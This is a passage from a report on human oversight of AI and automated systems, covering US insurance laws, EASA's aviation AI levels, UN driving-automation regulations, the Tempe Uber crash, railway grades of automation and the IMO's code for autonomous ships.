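| California, Physicians Make Decisions Act | January 2025 | Only a physician or another competent licensed professional may decide to deny, delay or change care for lack of medical necessity |
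| Texas, Senate Bill 815 | September 2025 | An automated system may not make any part of an adverse decision in an insurer's review |
| Arizona, House Bill 2175 | July 2026 | The insurer's medical director must review each medical-necessity denial and use independent judgement |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1188 | September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI in diagnosis must review the records it creates and tell patients about its use |
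| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act | August 2025 | A licensed professional must review and approve any AI-generated treatment plan in therapy |

California's law bans software from denying, delaying or changing treatment, but an insurer can probably still let software approve routine requests at once. The law thus requires human review where errors do more harm, since an unjustified denial can leave a patient without treatment, while an unjustified approval mostly costs the insurer money. A clinician who refuses a request must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The software may not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

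A signature alone wouldn't meet that standard, but a regulator may struggle to prove that a clinician only signed. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had used an algorithm to help reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Cigna disputed the account. None of the insurance laws in the table sets a minimum review time, so a regulator would have to ask for records of which documents the reviewer opened and for how long.

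Another Californian law, Assembly Bill 3030, encourages human review but doesn't require it. Clinics must label AI-generated messages to patients about their health unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. A busy clinic therefore has a reason to claim that someone reviewed every message, and patients can't tell whether the claim is true.

Professional bodies also place responsibility on the clinician. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the authorities that license American doctors, advised that physicians remain accountable for their use of AI and should be able to give a reason for following or rejecting its recommendations. In a policy adopted in June 2025, the American Medical Association called for AI tools to provide explanations that doctors can interpret and act on, and for an independent third party, not the developer, to judge whether they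 do. Such explanations would help a doctor justify her decision, but the third party should also test whether they help her find errors.

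## Aviation

Neither Europe nor the United States yet has general, binding rules on how people must oversee AI in aviation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, has made the most detailed proposals. The evidence a company must supply would depend on how much authority its AI system has and how much harm a failure could do. EASA has also suggested that some AI tools may not need qualification (formal proof that a tool is reliable enough to depend on) if staff fully and independently verify all their output.

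### Four levels of authority

In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) distinguished four levels of AI. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with a user or contributing to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, at Level 2 it decides or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human intervention.

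EASA's latest concept paper, which develops ideas for future rules, divides these levels further. The table follows *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the paper's opening chapters. The last column gives the closest match among the arrangements for an individual decision.

| Level | What the AI does | Who holds authority | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses data in the background | A person | No decision to check |
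| 1A | Sharpens what a person perceives | A person | Decision support |
| 1B | Helps a person choose a decision or action | A person | Human verification |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically to help a person reach her goal | A person, who can override at any moment; the AI has partial authority | Human supervision |
| 2B, collaboration | Acts automatically towards a goal it shares with a person | As in 2A; the person is still mainly responsible | Human supervision |
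| 3A | Decides and acts; a remote person can step in when alerted | The AI | Supervision only after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody involved | The AI | Autonomous operation |

For human verification, the important step is from Level 1B to 2A. At 1B nothing happens until a person decides, while at 2A the AI can act first and the person has to override it. The blog post treats the later step from Level 2 to Level 3 as the most important, because the AI then has full authority. The change at 2A is not clear from the word "cooperation", so anyone buying a Level 2 system should ask which actions it can take before a person approves them.

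In Halldale's aviation training article *Navigating the Runway*, the head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez said that EASA expected no approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035. However, EASA is already drafting requirements for Level 2.

### One turn at two levels

An air traffic control tool that proposes a 20-degree turn is at Level 1B if the controller has to accept the turn and give the instruction. If the supplier adds a function that sends the turn to the aircraft by data link unless the controller cancels it, the tool moves to Level 2, even if the software that calculates the turn hasn't changed.

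Much of the evidence would be the same at either level. The supplier has to show that the tool performs well throughout its operating domain, that the training data represent the airspace, and that unusual inputs don't disrupt it. The more damage a failure could do, the more thorough this evidence must be. For air traffic systems, EASA expresses the required thoroughness as a software assurance level. The new function could raise the assurance level, because a wrong turn instruction would reach the pilot unless the controller stopped it.

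The evidence about the controller changes more. EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. At Level 1B, the supplier could answer by inserting wrong turns among the tool's proposals in a simulator and counting how many the controllers reject. At Level 2, it would have to show that a controller busy with other aircraft notices a turn she didn't order, recognises that it is wrong and cancels it in time.

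The controller would have little time. An airliner flying at 480 knots covers eight nautical miles in a minute. If it turned 20 degrees off course, after a minute it would be about 2.7 nautical miles to the side of its original track, more than half of the five that controllers usually keep between aircraft at the same height. A controller who spent the same minute checking a proposal at Level 1B would also lose time, but the aircraft would still be on its expected course.

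### What the 2025 proposal would require

EASA published its first proposed AI requirements, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The AI Act's article on human oversight doesn't apply directly to aviation products, so EASA is using the notice to turn the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into detailed specifications for aviation.

The notice covers Levels 1 and 2. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone publication 120magl, the notice excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that keep learning in use, and AI verification tools that work without independent human checks.

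120magl describes a specification on human-centred design with four main requirements. The system must explain its output to the user, support a shared understanding of the situation, let the person and the AI reallocate tasks between them, and help manage errors. 120magl gives the example of an air traffic assistant, which has to explain its proposals clearly and let controllers override them instantly.

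EASA's conference paper adds that a "clear and workable human role" includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. The table shows how these could apply to the tool that sends turn instructions by data link.

| Topic | A workable version for the tool |
|---|---|
| Explanation | Shows both flight paths and any other aircraft the new course would approach |
| Alerting | Signals each turn it sends, and warns when it fails or leaves its operating domain |
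| Override | Lets the controller cancel a turn and restore the old course in one step |
| Recovery | Leaves the controller with a display and a workload she can manage alone |
| Training | Includes practice with wrong turns and with the tool switched off |

A good explanation on a controller's screen is short. EASA distinguishes operational explanations, which give users what they need at that moment, from technical explanations for engineers and accident investigators. Neither kind guarantees that a controller will spot a mistake. Clinicians who saw explanations of a biased AI model's advice were barely more accurate than those who saw no explanations, so suppliers should test controllers with and without them.

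Organisations would also have to monitor a system after it enters service. EASA told Halldale that organisations would need measurable performance indicators and traceable records, and could update a model only through a controlled change process. This should help people checking the AI, because the errors they have learned to look for won't change without notice.

### The status of the proposals

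The notice is still a proposal. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that comments had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to them. A second proposal is due to add the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gave 2026 as the planned date, but in September AVweb still described the second proposal as a future step. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for this work, lists the regulations on air operations, aircraft maintenance and controllers' licences among those EASA intends to amend. Until EASA amends them, the general requirements have no force in a control centre or repair shop.

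EASA's concept papers aren't binding, but they can affect manufacturers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. In its AI roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying the papers through special conditions, which are requirements for products that the ordinary specifications don't fully cover. The UK CAA has consulted on a special condition for machine learning because it considered the existing specifications for small aeroplanes inadequate.

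Dubois wrote in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA would probably first certify systems that warn crews of a runway overrun, then systems that detect other aircraft.

### Oversight when the person is remote or absent

EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments until 12 August. Issue 03 extends the guidance to Level 3 and to operations in which the user is "either remotely present, or not present", as EASA's announcement put it (EASA, 2026). These could include drone flights and, eventually, airliners with fewer pilots. Like Issue 02, it is a basis for later rules and creates no duties itself.

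*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* introduces two forms of oversight. Under remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system", built to imitate an attentive person, does the monitoring.

Remote oversight can't catch an error that triggers no alert. In Ohio in 2003, grid operators whose alarm software had failed took the silence to mean that all was well. An AI system can also give a wrong answer without indicating doubt, especially outside its operating domain. The alert should therefore come from a monitor that doesn't depend on the AI. The remote supervisor also needs time to understand a situation she wasn't following. If a drone needs a decision within 10 seconds and she needs 40 to work out what is happening, she can't intervene in time.

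Delegated oversight works only if the second system can detect what the first one misses. If both rely on the same camera, both will fail in fog. An overseer with its own radar and a fixed minimum distance from other aircraft would be more convincing, but it would be a technical limit rather than a human check. EASA designed both delegated and remote oversight to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee a system. Remote oversight might satisfy it if the alerts are reliable. It is hard to see how delegated oversight could satisfy it, since the overseer is a machine imitating a person, although lawmakers may adapt the requirement when they write it into aviation law.

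Issue 03 would also give credit for safety benefits. Certification has traditionally considered only what happens when equipment fails. EASA proposes that a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than its failures would otherwise require. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would decide each case. A company could gather the evidence by running the system in "shadow operations" alongside real ones.

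Counting benefits makes sense because keeping a useful system out of service can also lead to deaths. But the estimate would have to include how the system affects the people who work with it. A traffic detector that spots more aircraft than pilots do would bring a smaller benefit if pilots stopped looking out of the window.

### When a human check can replace qualification

EASA's September 2026 conference paper also covers AI tools that approved organisations, such as aircraft repair shops, use in their own work. If staff fully and independently verify a tool's outputs, the tool may not need qualification. If they rely on an output in a safety-related activity without such verification, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. Decisions about qualification would depend on the safety rules for each part of aviation, and the paper has no legal force.

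Suppose a repair shop uses an AI tool to find cracks in ultrasonic images of metal parts. EASA's 2024 concept paper includes this kind of damage detection among its examples. The shop takes 20,000 images a year, of which 40 show a crack. The tool flags 90% of the images that show a crack and 2% of those that don't.

| What the inspector examines | Full check? | Independent check? | Does the tool need qualification? |
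|---|---|---|---|
| Every image, before seeing the tool's marks | Yes | Yes, unless the image itself is faulty | Perhaps not |
| Every image, with the marks showing | Yes | Doubtful | Probably |
| Only the marked images | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| The marked images and a tenth of the others | No | Only for the unmarked sample | Yes |

An inspector who examines only the marked images looks at 435 instead of 20,000. But the tool misses four cracks a year, and those parts go back into service without anyone looking at their images. If she also examines a tenth of the unmarked images, she has about a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one of the four. A sample can help the shop monitor the tool, but it leaves the results for the other parts unverified.

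Examining every image with the marks showing is a full check but probably not an independent one. The British mammogram readers also looked at every image, but when they worked with the AI tool, they overlooked more of the cancers it had missed than when they worked alone.

If an inspector examines every image before seeing the tool's marks, the shop saves no work but gains a second opinion. If she also finds 90% of cracks, she misses four a year on her own. The tool would mark most of those, provided it tends to miss different cracks. If the two miss cracks independently, about one crack every two and a half years would get past both. She must look again at the images that only the tool marked, and must not drop a finding of her own because the tool didn't mark it. If the ultrasonic probe was in the wrong place, neither she nor the tool can see the crack, so the most critical parts may need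 a second inspection method.

EASA's principle therefore helps tools that add a second opinion more than tools that replace human work. A company that buys the crack detector to save labour will want its inspectors to examine only marked images, and will then have to show how often the tool misses a crack. It should need more evidence for a turbine disc, which can break apart and throw fragments through the aircraft if cracked, than for a cabin panel, where a crack is a nuisance.

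Some tools would almost always need qualification. EASA's 2024 concept paper also lists a system that would control corrosion by scheduling inspections based on how each aircraft has been used. When the system postpones an inspection, the only way to check that decision fully is to inspect the aircraft on the original date, which defeats the tool's purpose.

The principle resembles the FDA's exemption for software whose advice clinicians can review, because both accept a human check in place of evidence about the software. EASA's principle is stricter because it depends on staff actually verifying the outputs, while the FDA requires only that the maker intend for clinicians to be able to review the advice. But EASA's paper doesn't specify how many errors the check has to catch. An aviation authority could reasonably ask the shop to test its inspectors with images of known cracks before accepting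 their checks as a substitute for qualification.

### The American approach and the joint standard

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, has started from individual projects rather than general requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, compare the two agencies from the industry's side in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance contains principles, not detailed certification rules. The agency wants to use existing approval processes where they work, begin with low-risk functions, and at first approve only models that no longer learn once in service. It also warns against treating AI as a person, because responsibility has to stay with designers and developers.

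An early project was a Collins function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing power. The FAA and Collins agreed on how to show that the network met the existing rules, and recorded the agreement in an issue paper, a document the FAA uses to settle new certification questions case by case.

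Aviation software has design assurance levels from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. The altitude function was at level D because it only gives recommendations and a pilot always decides. That is reasonable for altitudes, since a poor choice mostly wastes fuel and the pilot normally needs a controller's permission to climb. It would be much less reasonable for a tool that recommended an evasive turn seconds before a collision, because the pilot couldn't check the turn in time.

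The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are preparing a joint standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, that both agencies could accept. It describes how to develop a machine-learning component, from collecting the data to installing the finished model. The working group scheduled the first release for mid-2026. It limited that release to levels C and D because its members couldn't agree on guidance for A and B. EASA likewise said it would at first reject machine-learning components at levels A and B.

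According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA and the FAA both had reservations about the draft standard. EASA worried that the standard would come too late for its own rules. The FAA objected that the draft focused on how developers build a model rather than on how the finished model performs. The FAA wants applicants to measure properties such as the model's expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

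The FAA's measurements would be more useful than a record of careful development to someone designing a human check. Whether a check reduces errors depends on how often the AI is wrong, which a development record doesn't show. Good records of the training data would still help to show where the measured error rate applies, for example whether the data included flights in icy conditions.

### Objections from pilots and manufacturers

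EASA cautions that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and that users may trust a system too much or too little. The controller on duty at Überlingen was formally in the loop, but he was working alone and without his visual conflict alert.

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots' unions, wants firmer limits on what AI may decide. It told Halldale that people must remain "the sole decision-making authority". Given how immature the technology is, it warned against rules that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority where safety is at stake. The objection applies most directly to Level 2. The ECA also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach a decision.

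The ECA would in effect keep safety-critical AI at Level 1, where a person has to approve each action. This would rule out AI for actions that are too urgent to wait for approval, even if the AI made fewer mistakes than a pilot. The demand for traceable decisions is harder to rebut, because although conventional autopilots also act without approval, engineers can trace their actions to rules that a person wrote.

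*ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), a joint paper by ECA and the international pilots' federation, IFALPA, argues that people must keep full control and accountability. African Pilot (2026) reported the two organisations' reasoning that anyone responsible for an outcome must understand the system and have control over it to match that responsibility. By that test, an air traffic service that uses a Level 2 tool shouldn't blame a controller who had too little time to recognise a wrong turn and cancel it.

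Manufacturers worry more about cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that if Europe and the United States demand different evidence, companies will have to certify the same system twice, and some may abandon systems that would have improved safety.

EASA (2025) surveyed European aviation professionals about eight hypothetical uses of AI. Respondents rated their acceptance at 4.4 out of 7 on average, and about two-thirds rejected at least one use. Respondents also feared that people would lose skills if AI took over their tasks. This loss of skills could weaken human checks even at Level 1, because a controller who no longer works out aircraft turns herself has less to compare the AI's proposal with.

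## Road, rail and sea transport

A person cannot approve each steering and braking command in a moving car before it takes effect. The car needs new commands many times a second, and at 100 km/h it would travel 56 metres while a driver took two seconds to approve braking. Road rules therefore require a person to supervise the driving system or be ready to take over from it, or they allow the car to drive without either.

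Railways can rely on technical limits they built long before AI. Ships in open water often move slowly enough for a person to approve a change of course.

### Who is driving at each SAE level

SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment, as in emergency braking | Drives |
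| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises all the time |
| 3 | Does all the driving within its operating domain | Takes over when asked |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain, and reaches a safe state by itself if something goes wrong | Need not respond |
| 5 | As level 4, wherever a person could drive | Need not respond |

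The most important step for the driver is from level 2 to level 3. At both levels the car can steer, brake and accelerate on a motorway, but at level 2 the driver must keep watching the road because the system depends on it. At level 3 the driver may look away until the car alerts them to take over.

The levels describe how a person and a system share the driving, but don't determine who is legally liable. For level 2, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) states that the driver always remains responsible. (UNECE is the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the negotiations on international vehicle rules.) At higher levels, liability depends on national law.

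### Watching the driver at level 2

Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver supervises. It warns that the better such a system works, the more drivers will trust it and the less they will watch. The car must therefore monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Under the original 2024 text, if the driver looks away while the car is moving faster than 10 km/h, the car must respond no later than the times below. The distances assume a steady 100 km/h.

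| Time since the driver looked away | Latest response | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Warning to look at the road | 139 m |
| 8 seconds | Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 222 m |
| 13 seconds | Instruction to take control at once | 361 m |
| 18 seconds | The car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 500 m |

A driver can thus travel more than 100 metres without looking before the first warning is due. Looking back at the road for as little as 0.2 seconds can count as paying attention again, though manufacturers must have a way of dealing with repeated short glances away. UNECE concedes that the monitoring can't directly detect a driver who is looking at the road but thinking about something else. Where a driver is looking is weak evidence that human checking is working, as it was with the radiologists who missed cancers when using AI.

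A lane change is one kind of decision in a car that does leave time for approval. Under the 2024 text, the car may propose the change but must not start it unless the driver confirms. The driver can check the proposal independently by looking in the mirror and over her shoulder.

Newer versions remove this approval step. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), a statement by a European road safety group, reported that rules endorsed by a UN working party in January would let cars overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel only on motorways and would still be responsible for every manoeuvre. The 2024 text already provided that a car should, where possible, announce its own manoeuvres at least three seconds ahead. In those three seconds the driver has to notice the announcement, check the mirror and, if necessary, stop the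 car from moving over.

Some governments were uneasy too. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*, a page in a vehicle regulation database, records that Norway welcomed better driver monitoring but feared that the changes would bring assistance too close to automated driving. China asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force replied that each new version adds uses rather than correcting safety defects. That reply leaves China's question open, because each added use also requires the driver to supervise more.

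A first set of amendments to Regulation 171 became binding on 26 September 2025 for the countries that apply it, according to a United Nations treaty notice (2025). The working party sent the January 2026 version to a vote in June. Amendments must also go through a six-month objection period, so the January version could not have become binding by early October.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. A safety driver was at the wheel to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its investigation in 2019.

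The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict that she was walking into the car's path.

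About 1.2 seconds before impact, the system detected that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases, to avoid hard braking after false alarms, and relied on the safety driver to act. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber's design also switched off the manufacturer's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving.

The safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least reduce the force of the impact. It named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

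The NTSB also listed failures by Uber. The company rarely reviewed recordings from the camera pointed at the driver, so it didn't know how often its safety drivers looked at their phones. It had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It also had no adequate way of dealing with the complacency that sets in when a system works well, although research on vigilance had long predicted this complacency.

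Uber had relied on the safety driver without measuring whether she was an effective safeguard. Reviewing ten minutes of video from each driver every week might have revealed her inattention. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone fits this outcome well, although the driver was in fact inattentive.

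### The ten-second takeover

At level 3 the driver may stop watching the road, so the difficulty shifts to having the driver take back control. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which do all the driving on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h, but the 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h.

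When such a system can't continue, it issues a "transition demand", asking the driver to take over. It must strengthen the request within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, but may start at once after a severe failure.

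At 100 km/h a car covers about 278 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, normally the highest target the regulation allows, it needs another 96 metres to stop, for a total of 374 metres. At 130 km/h the total is about 524 metres. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

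The system can't give the driver ten seconds' notice of an unexpected hazard. If a car travelling at 100 km/h detects a lorry's dropped load from 150 metres away, it would reach the load in 5.4 seconds. The regulation therefore requires the system to keep driving during the handover and to make an emergency manoeuvre if a collision is imminent.

Some drivers also need more than ten seconds. The formula for late responses in nuclear control rooms can illustrate this. If the median driver needed six seconds to put down a book, look at the traffic and take the wheel, and response times varied as much as in the nuclear example (σ = 0.5), about 15% of drivers would need more than ten seconds. Under Regulation 157, the car slows to a stop if the driver takes too long, which is much better than continuing with nobody driving.

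The car must also check that the driver can respond. It must request a takeover if she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt. It must also have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement. If those signs stop, it warns her and, after at most 15 seconds, requests a takeover. A driver who fell asleep could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about 1.5 kilometres at 100 km/h, before the car began to stop, which is acceptable only because the system does all the driving during that time.

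Pulling over isn't always safe either. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi began to pull over, dragging her about six metres. A person who could see where she was would not have moved the car.

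### The UN regulation on automated driving

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving systems, including those that need no driver. One is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can write into their own law. The other, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early October. UN News (2026) reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the new rules were expected to take effect in about a month. But on 30 July the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice for Regulation 185 that opened a six-month period for objections. If no more than a fifth of the countries object, the regulation will enter into force around the end of January 2027.

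The two texts require the manufacturer to provide evidence that the system is safe, rather than requiring a driver to stay attentive. UN News lists an audited safety management system, credible tests, a data recorder and continued monitoring after sale. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. However, Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the global text sets no measurable performance requirements. The text requires, for example, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but does not set a number of test kilometres or a tolerable crash rate. Approval authorities will therefore have to judge how much evidence is enough.

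Both texts distinguish between features with and without a "fallback user", a person who must take over on request. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security software vendor AUTOCRYPT, a system with a fallback user must confirm that this person is ready before it hands over control. If nobody responds, the car must reach a safe state by itself.

### Responsibility in Britain and the United States

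Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles liability more clearly than the UN rules do. Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. A car that relies on a watching driver therefore can't count as self-driving.

An authorised company is responsible for how a qualifying car drives. Some cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person inside who must be able to take over on request. While the system is driving, this person is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or running a red light, but stays responsible for matters such as insurance. The immunity ends if the person ignores a takeover request until the time allowed runs out. On journeys without a user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the vehicle. The government planned to have the whole Act in effect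 in the second half of 2027.

The Act makes the developer responsible for the system's errors and the user responsible only for responding to a clear request. The Tempe driver would not have had this immunity, because her job was to monitor the road.

In the United States, federal law governs how companies build vehicles, and the states govern who may drive on their roads. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which don't require a person to supervise an automated driving system or specify how well it must drive. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from standards written for human drivers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report crashes involving automated and assisted driving, and it can order recalls. The European Transport Safety Council wants an equivalent European agency, because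 no central EU body monitors such crashes.

NHTSA published the draft global regulation for comment in the Federal Register. The regulation would bind manufacturers in the United States only if the agency made it a federal rule, because adoption by the UN doesn't make it American law.

California also requires its own permits for testing and for commercial use. Regulations from 2018 require a driverless test car to have a communication link to a remote operator, who must hold the right driving licence and monitor the car. The operator may be able to drive or stop the car, but the regulations don't require this. In 2025, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed separating remote drivers from remote assistants and setting qualifications for each, so companies need to check which version of the regulations applies to their permits. Since July 2026, another state law, Assembly Bill 1777,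 has let police send a company a notice of noncompliance when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The law also requires a way for emergency workers at the scene to speak to a remote human operator.

### Remote assistants

A remote assistant helps a driverless car with a decision but doesn't steer it. Suppose a delivery van blocks a narrow street. The car stops and sends its camera images and a proposed path across the centre line to an office. The assistant looks at the images and approves or refuses the path.

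This is human verification, and it works because the car has already stopped, which gives the assistant perhaps a minute to decide instead of a fraction of a second. She usually sees only what the car's cameras show, so she lacks independent information, and both she and the car may miss a cyclist behind the van. The car must therefore keep looking for hazards after she approves the manoeuvre and be able to abandon it.

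The new UN regulation contains little about remote support for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a proposal whose sponsor counted 19 references to remote support in the text, of which only "remote termination" was defined. The working group has listed remote assistance as a topic for later. A proposed explanation in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would define both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" as support with tactical decisions while the system does all of the driving.

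Remote assistance is also limited by how many requests staff can answer at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis blocked junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo said that its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes requested confirmation from staff, and that the outage had caused a spike in requests, which delayed the answers. A company that employs enough staff for an average hour will run short in this kind of event, because many cars send requests at the same time. Before it lets cars cross dark junctions without confirmation, it needs evidence that they can do so safely.

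### Grades of automation on the railway

Railways use their own scale, the grades of automation (GoA) in the international standard IEC 62290.

| Grade | Who drives | Who handles doors and emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver or other staff |
| GoA 1 | Driver, with automatic train protection | Driver or other staff |
| GoA 2 | The train, between stations | Driver in the cab |
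| GoA 3 | The train | Attendant on board |
| GoA 4 | The train | Automatic systems and a control centre |

Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway carry an attendant, while those on the Copenhagen Metro run without staff on board. Nobody approves each acceleration or braking command on either system, because two technical limits serve much of the same purpose as approval.

Interlocking equipment does not give a train permission to enter a route until the points are locked in position and no conflicting route is set. Train protection continuously calculates the highest speed at which the train could still stop in time and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it. Neither system depends on the software that plans the timetable or drives the train. If an AI dispatching tool requests a route that would send two trains towards each other, the interlocking will not set the route.

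A railway can therefore let such a tool set routes without human approval if the remaining errors are tolerable. The interlocking would not stop the tool from sending an express into a siding or holding a full train in a hot tunnel. A controller should at least supervise decisions that could strand a train, because stranded passengers sometimes force the doors and walk along the track.

These limits work only if their sensors do, and an operator may notice a failure too late to make up for it. In Washington in June 2009, a metro train in automatic mode ran into the back of a stationary one, killing nine people, including the operator of the moving train. The NTSB found that a faulty track circuit had failed to detect the stationary train, so the control system treated the line ahead as clear. The operator applied the emergency brake when she saw the train, but too late to stop. The transit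 authority had developed a better test for its circuits after an earlier near-collision but hadn't made sure that maintenance staff used it.

### What a controlled environment changes

Interlocking and train protection systems monitor trains, points and signals. On a closed metro line with fences, platform-edge doors and no level crossings, this covers most of what a train could hit. On an open line, a train could also hit a lorry on a crossing, a fallen tree or a person on the track, none of which the interlocking normally detects.

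A train driver can prevent only some collisions. A train at 160 km/h, braking at 1 metre per second squared, needs almost a kilometre to stop, which is often further than the driver can see. The driver may still slow the train before a collision, warn other trains and help passengers afterwards. A railway that wants to run trains without drivers has to replace those tasks as well as the driving.

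Automation is safer in a closed environment because designers have far fewer events to foresee and stopping is usually a safe response. Mining companies create such an environment for driverless haul trucks by controlling who may enter the area where the trucks work. The protection depends on enforcing those controls. If a contractor drives in without the equipment that makes a vehicle visible to the trucks, safety evidence collected without such intrusions no longer applies.

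Regulation 157 restricts lane keeping systems to roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians, such as motorways, because these are partly controlled environments. Uber, by contrast, had tested its car on a road that people crossed on foot.

### The code for autonomous ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has developed a code for what it calls maritime autonomous surface ships. The code is meant for cargo ships. Under the IMO's timetable, a voluntary code is due in 2026 and, after a period for gathering experience, a mandatory code takes effect on 1 January 2032.

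The IMO distinguished four degrees of autonomy in an earlier review of its rules, completed in 2021. At the first, seafarers on board use automated support. At the second, people ashore control the ship but seafarers are on board. At the third, people ashore control the ship and nobody is on board. At the fourth, the ship's own system decides what to do. A ship can change between degrees during a voyage, for example by taking a crew on board before it enters a harbour, so it has to be clear which degree applies at each stage.

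The IMO's working group on legal questions agreed that every autonomous ship needs a human master who is responsible for it, whatever its degree of autonomy. The master need not be on board but must have the means to intervene when necessary. Remote operators work under the master from a centre ashore and need training for the functions they control. The owner must define the conditions in which the ship may operate and a fallback state for when it leaves those conditions or loses contact.

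At sea, an operator often has time to do more than supervise. Suppose an autonomous ship and a crewed ship are approaching head-on at 15 knots each, and the autonomous ship proposes a turn when they are six nautical miles apart, 12 minutes before they would meet. If the turn has to begin by the time they are three nautical miles apart, a remote operator has six minutes to compare it with the radar picture and call the other ship by radio. The call gives her independent information, because the other crew can report what they see and intend to do. In a crowded harbour she might have only seconds, which would limit her to supervising.

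The six minutes also depend on the ship's link to the shore. If the link fails, the ship must be able to avoid a collision without the remote operator. Stopping is not always safe, because a ship without power in a gale can drift onto rocks. So an owner who relies on a remote operator's approval in open water must still prove that the ship can handle the same traffic alone for as long as the link might be down.

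## Building, testing and maintaining the check

Before an organisation switches on an AI tool, it should measure how well its staff do the same task without it. It will need this baseline to tell whether the tool helps and whether staff are losing skill. It can't reliably measure this afterwards, because people may work differently once they are used to AI. The organisation can then design the check, test it with deliberate errors and monitor it in service.

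### Writing down what to verify

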